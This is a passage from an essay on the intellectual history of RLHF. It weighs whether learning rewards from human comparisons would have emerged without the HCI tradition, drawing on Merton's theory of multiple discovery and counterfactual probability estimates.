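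That paper appeared in July 2017, a month after the human preferences paper, and used simulated raters. The following spring, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) studied feedback from users, and *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined how reliable human feedback is and how well a system can learn from it. Both cite the earlier translation work, so they continued a line that had started independently. But they are weaker evidence of independence than the 2015 and 2016 papers, because by 2018 anyone in the field could have read Christiano's paper.

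The translation researchers also had some exposure to ideas about interaction. One of the 2016 papers has "interactive NLP" (natural language processing) in its title. Their interest may have come from HCI, or just from translators' long practice of correcting machine output.

The closest parallel in time and method comes from robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learned a reward function from a person's choices between two trajectories. Their reasons were much the same as Christiano's, namely that people find some movements hard to demonstrate or to rate with a number.

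Sadigh and colleagues concentrated on choosing good questions. Each answer makes some reward functions less plausible, and their program looks for the question that will eliminate as many as possible. Suppose 100 reward functions remain. If 90 of them favour the first of two trajectories, the likely answer eliminates only 10. A question that splits them evenly eliminates 50 whatever the person says. The actual method weights a continuous range of reward functions, but the principle is similar.

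The 2017 human preferences method picked its questions from clips the policy had already produced. Sadigh and colleagues instead constructed new trajectories for their questions, which obeyed the physics of the system, including other moving cars or people. In a driving simulation, their method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct them. They then ran a study with real users.

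Sadigh and colleagues presented "Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions" at a conference in July 2017, so they had almost certainly finished the work before Christiano's team posted their paper in June. They say they built on label ranking, the technique Cheng and colleagues had used in 2011, and not on interactive classifiers or TAMER. They did not train a deep reinforcement learning agent on Atari games. But even without the OpenAI and DeepMind project, a reward function learned from people's comparisons would still have been published that summer.

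Researchers were also applying reward learning to deep networks in other ways. Christiano and colleagues placed their work in a "recent trend" of scaling up reward learning, and their first example was a 2016 paper in which Chelsea Finn and others used inverse reinforcement learning to learn rewards from demonstrations. Someone who knew that work and Akrour's could have combined them by replacing the demonstrations with comparisons.

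### What multiple discovery can show

Sociologists have long had an explanation for coincidences like these. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that the history of science records thousands of similar discoveries made independently. Such cases suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Merton had made a stronger claim in 1961, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, if the only person to make a discovery had failed, someone else would have made it.

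The history of learning from preferences fits this well. Two groups trained agents from comparisons in 2011, Wilson's group did so with comparisons of short clips in 2012, and Sadigh's group developed a very similar method in 2017. Christiano had described his own version in his essays by about the start of 2016.

However, these discoveries may not have been as independent of one another as the argument requires. Merton himself explained multiples by saying that scientists who are far apart respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". If HCI was one of those forces, several of the discoveries might not have happened without it.

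The chance that someone would have reached the method can depend heavily on what the research groups had in common, as well as on how many there were. Suppose five groups each had a 40% chance of reaching it by 2018. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If all five relied on the same source and would succeed or fail together, it would be 40%.

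Some of these projects had a good deal in common. Cheng's group and Sadigh's both used label ranking. Sadigh and her co-authors worked at Berkeley, where Christiano had been a doctoral student, and one of them, Dragan, had co-written a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that Christiano's team cited. Sadigh's project and Christiano's therefore probably shouldn't count as fully independent.

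But most of the shared sources lie outside HCI. The groups drew on preference learning, inverse reinforcement learning, and formulas for choice that statisticians and psychologists had published decades before Crayons. The objection therefore weakens the claim that RLHF was inevitable more than the claim that it could have developed without HCI. The absence of preference learning would have mattered much more than the absence of HCI.

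#### How often someone else makes the same discovery

Lists of famous coincidences, such as Newton and Leibniz inventing calculus, can make multiple discovery look more common than it is. Clancy reviewed attempts to measure it in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, this implies about a 2.5% chance of being beaten over a whole project. A study of structural biology from 1999 to 2017 found that more than one team had independently worked out 2.9% of the protein structures.

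If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing an idea each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54% to 67%, so most papers would not be replaced in that time. If the annual chance is 10%, that figure drops to 12%. Clancy found good evidence that more researchers compete to publish an idea when they can see in advance that it will matter. He concluded that the main lines of knowledge are robust but the smaller offshoots are not, and that the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

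RLHF may have been one of those fragile discoveries. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and that many alignment researchers agreed. If he is right, few people were competing to build a large-scale version, even though the idea was already in print.

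Merton's theory allows for this. He stressed that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has properly identified because historians see the scientists who solved a problem and rarely know how many others worked on it and failed. If the number of people working on a problem falls far enough, its solution "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

Several groups published some form of the idea of learning a reward from people's judgments within a few years, so the idea did not depend on any one of them. Its application to deep reinforcement learning was less certain to happen, because it took a team with a lot of computing power, experience with deep networks, and a reason to think that human feedback was worth the trouble, which in 2017 came from alignment research.

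### The 2023 argument about who else would have built RLHF

Two months after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano replied to people who feared that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making AI more useful. One of his arguments was that others would have developed it anyway. He wrote that RLHF becomes more important over time, but that it also becomes "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it".

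A commenter, apparently the person Christiano calls Oliver in a later footnote, disagreed. The commenter thought that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half between them. The commenter excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI, and argued that someone else should have built RLHF by then if it had been so obviously coming.

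The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was in fact about two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which strengthens the commenter's argument. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow on human preferences in 2022. But Sparrow was hardly an independent discovery, because it was built with help from Geoffrey Irving, who had led a team at OpenAI that applied RLHF to language models.

Christiano replied that he was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have made that move without the earlier work, and would then have built RLHF or something equally good. The commenter was unconvinced, since Schulman also cared about safety and worked at the same company. The commenter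 wrote that RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano would be better evidence.

Both had a point, partly because they were asking about different periods. The commenter's evidence suggests that RLHF for language models would have come noticeably later without Christiano and his colleagues, but does not show that it would never have come. Christiano had accepted that timing mattered, and wrote elsewhere in the comments that doing things "sooner and in a different way" is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He also had a personal stake in the answer, because the more replaceable his work was, the less responsible he was for any harm it did.

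Christiano's argument was about removing alignment researchers from history, and it applies less easily to removing HCI researchers. If he was right, people outside his circle would eventually have built RLHF, and some of them might have come from the TAMER group. HCI research could therefore have been an important backup, one that would have led to the method if alignment researchers had not, without having been needed in the actual history.

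If the commenter was right, RLHF depended on a small circle of people to appear when it did. Their thinking would then matter more, and the surviving record of it from before 2017 contains very little HCI. The commenter's position therefore gives HCI no extra credit, even though it seems more favourable to a finding of dependence. Removing both the alignment researchers and the broad HCI tradition would probably have done much more harm than removing either alone.

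### The case for dependence

The best argument that HCI shaped the method starts with TAMER's date. Knox and Stone had a learned model of human reward by 2008, three years before Akrour's first paper on preferences, and by 2012 they were using that model as the reward function for reinforcement learning. Real people trained their agents, including some who could not program, while most of the early papers on preferences used a program in place of the expert. The TAMER papers therefore gave more evidence that ordinary people could train an agent.

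The 2017 team could easily have known this. Leike had co-written a paper that discussed TAMER, and in 2016 Christiano and Amodei had cited Daniel's paper, which listed TAMER as related work.

TAMER might also have mattered without being anyone's direct source. Merton criticised the idea that when several people independently make the same discovery, all but one of them are superfluous. He pointed out that a published discovery can go unnoticed, and that other scientists are more likely to hear of it when several people make it. By 2016 a researcher might have met the idea of a learned human reward in papers on Tetris, robot swarms, grasping or dialogue. Without TAMER, the other papers would still have existed, but the idea would have been a little less conspicuous.

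HCI may also have made it respectable to study how non-experts teach machines. Thomaz, Breazeal, Knox, Amershi and others had treated people's teaching as a research problem for a decade, and by 2016 the subject had its own workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Christiano and colleagues listed four requirements for a solution, including that non-expert users be able to teach the agent, but cited no source for this one. Researchers seldom cite sources for assumptions they absorb from the work around them, so the missing citation is roughly what one would expect if HCI had shaped their thinking.

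This argument is hard to refute, but there is some evidence against it. If HCI had made learning from non-experts respectable among machine learning researchers, Christiano should have met less doubt before 2017. His colleagues objected that human evaluations cost too much, and TAMER did little to weaken that objection, because its trainers had to watch the agent as it learned.

The reviewers of the 2017 paper also treated learning from human preferences as an established subject, but they meant preference-based reinforcement learning. By then that field was respected enough that the paper could have been presented as a contribution to it, without help from HCI.

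Alignment researchers had their own reason to care about non-experts, whether or not anyone on the team had read about Sophie's Kitchen. Christiano wanted to train systems on human judgments because he expected AI to take on tasks whose goals nobody could write down. This plan needs a great many judgments, and it is of little use if only reinforcement learning specialists can supply them.

### The three removals

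The table lists each part of the 2017 method, the work that might have inspired it and that the harshest test would remove, and the sources that would remain.

| Part of the method | Possible sources removed | Sources left |
|---|---|---|
| A reward learned from human judgments | TAMER, Brochu's tools, dialogue research | Akrour and colleagues, 2011; RankNet; Christiano's essays |
| A policy trained on that reward | Knox and Stone, 2013; dialogue research | Akrour and colleagues, 2014; Daniel and colleagues, 2014; inverse reinforcement learning |
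| Comparisons of short clips | None | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 |
| Questions chosen by uncertainty | Brochu's tools | Daniel and colleagues, 2014; research on active learning |
| Feedback throughout training | Crayons, TAMER, Picbreeder | Akrour and colleagues, 2011; Christiano's essays |
| Teachers without expertise | Crayons, TAMER, Picbreeder | Akrour and colleagues, 2011; the needs of alignment research |
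| A display that helps people judge | HCI in general | Trial and error |

No part of the method has the HCI tradition as its only known source. This makes it more plausible that the method could have developed without that tradition, but researchers would still have had to find the other sources, take them seriously and use them.

#### Without tools for training classifiers

The 2017 method would probably have been almost the same without Crayons, CueFlik, the Wekinator and similar tools. The earlier papers on TAMER and on preferences do not build on these tools, so both lines of work would still have existed. Knox would have had fewer co-authors on *Power to the People*, and the Barcelona workshop would have been slightly smaller.

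Christiano's own account makes an unacknowledged influence from HCI less likely. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered running the first experiments with feedback computed by a program, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using human feedback immediately would be more compelling (*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*). Researchers who had started from interactive tools would hardly have considered experiments without a person giving the feedback.

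The method most resembles Crayons in that people keep giving feedback during training. But a team that had never heard of interactive machine learning would have seen the same Pong agent volleying endlessly, and would have had the same reason to keep asking people for feedback.

Without the HCI tradition, much the same method would very probably (around 97%) have appeared by mid-2018, within about a year of its actual date. This is the firmest of the three judgments because the citations, the essays, the acknowledged influences and the history of the project all suggest that the method came from outside the narrow HCI tradition. The remaining 3% is mainly for influence through conversation or the general intellectual climate, which would more likely have affected the date or the details than whether the method existed. HCI researchers did much of the later work on interfaces for human feedback,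 so this estimate does not extend to that work.

#### Without agents trained by live feedback

The second removal takes away much more than the first. It eliminates Cobot, Sophie's Kitchen, TAMER, COACH and the artificial arm, and with them most of the experiments in which ordinary people trained an agent. The preference papers would have had less related work to cite. Daniel's group would have needed another reason to expect human ratings to be noisy, but one would have been easy to find.

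Akrour's first method would still have existed, as far as anyone can tell from the 2011 paper, which cites no work on agents trained by people. Wilson's use of clips would have existed too. Christiano's team said it had followed these two sources most closely, and neither visibly drew on TAMER.

Without the HCI tradition, the most likely loss would have been confidence in human feedback. A cautious team without TAMER might have doubted that people outside the laboratory could give usable feedback, and might have spent longer on experiments with simulated answers, which Christiano had considered starting with anyway. The team would still have had some evidence from people, since Daniel's robot had learned to grasp from a person's ratings and Akrour's group had used a human expert's feedback to train a small robot in 2013. The 2017 experiments also took little human effort, as about an hour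 of someone's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

If the 2017 paper had appeared six months later, work on language might still have had to wait for better models, and the delay could have made no difference by 2019. Christiano intended to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. He and Alec Radford had built a prototype in mid-2017, using an older kind of network called an LSTM, but the results were not promising enough to scale up. Irving's team completed its first project on language only in 2019, after building a good deal of new software while colleagues were developing GPT-2.

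Without the HCI tradition, the method would probably still have used comparisons as feedback. TAMER learned from approval and disapproval of single actions, so its absence might have made comparisons more common, and the 2017 team chose them even with TAMER as a precedent. The discussion of earlier work would have been shorter, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* would have had fewer examples of agents that seek approval only for their next step.

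Without the HCI tradition, there is about an 85% chance that much the same method would have been developed by mid-2018. Most of the remaining probability is on a delay of a year or two, with perhaps 1% on nobody having built such a method by the end of 2022. Confidence in this estimate is moderate because Leike and Evans knew about TAMER, and it is impossible to tell from the documents how much that helped them believe the project would work.

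#### Without interactive evolution, design tools and dialogue research

Removing Picbreeder and the other programs for breeding designs would have made the least difference, because they had no reward model and Christiano's team mentioned them only briefly. Researchers could have realised without them that people can choose between two things on a screen.

Losing Brochu's tools would have mattered more, since Akrour's group named them as an inspiration for APRIL. Without them, the 2012 paper might have come later or used a different way of picking demonstrations. The group would still have had its own 2011 method and the recommender system from which it adapted its formula. The part of the 2017 method most like APRIL's question-picking was the rule of choosing clips by disagreement, which turned out to matter little. It made some of the 2017 agents worse, and Ibarz and colleagues dropped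 it a year later.

Spoken-dialogue research had come closer to the complete method. Christiano and colleagues cite the 2016 paper by El Asri, Pietquin and others, as well as a 2012 paper in which Hiroaki Sugiyama and others applied preference learning to dialogue control. Dialogue researchers were thus already using learned rewards for conversation, the application RLHF is now best known for. If deep learning researchers had neglected human feedback for a few more years, dialogue researchers would have been good candidates to develop the method for chatbots.

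Losing dialogue research would therefore have mattered more for who else could have built RLHF than for the ideas available to the 2017 team. That team had no evident need for it, since Christiano had described a question-answering program with a learned evaluator by about the beginning of 2016. But if his team had failed or lost interest, fewer people would have been left to build RLHF. They would have included Akrour's and Sadigh's groups, translation researchers, and people who worked on ranking for search engines.

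Without the HCI tradition, work in machine translation and search might well have produced something different. A method that grew out of translation would probably have used ratings of single outputs, at least at first. One that grew out of search might have begun with a fixed collection of graded examples, and researchers might have discovered only later that a policy learns to exploit a frozen reward model. Either method could have developed into something close to RLHF, but perhaps after several years and under another name.

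In this case, there is about a 75% chance that much the same method would have appeared by mid-2018, about a 23% chance that it would have appeared later or in a clearly different form, and about a 2% chance that it would not have appeared by the end of 2022. Confidence in these figures should be low, because each removal takes the imagined history further from the real one. By this stage the estimate depends heavily on Christiano and Amodei, who had already planned most of the experiment in 2016 and would still have had the money, computers and motive to run it.
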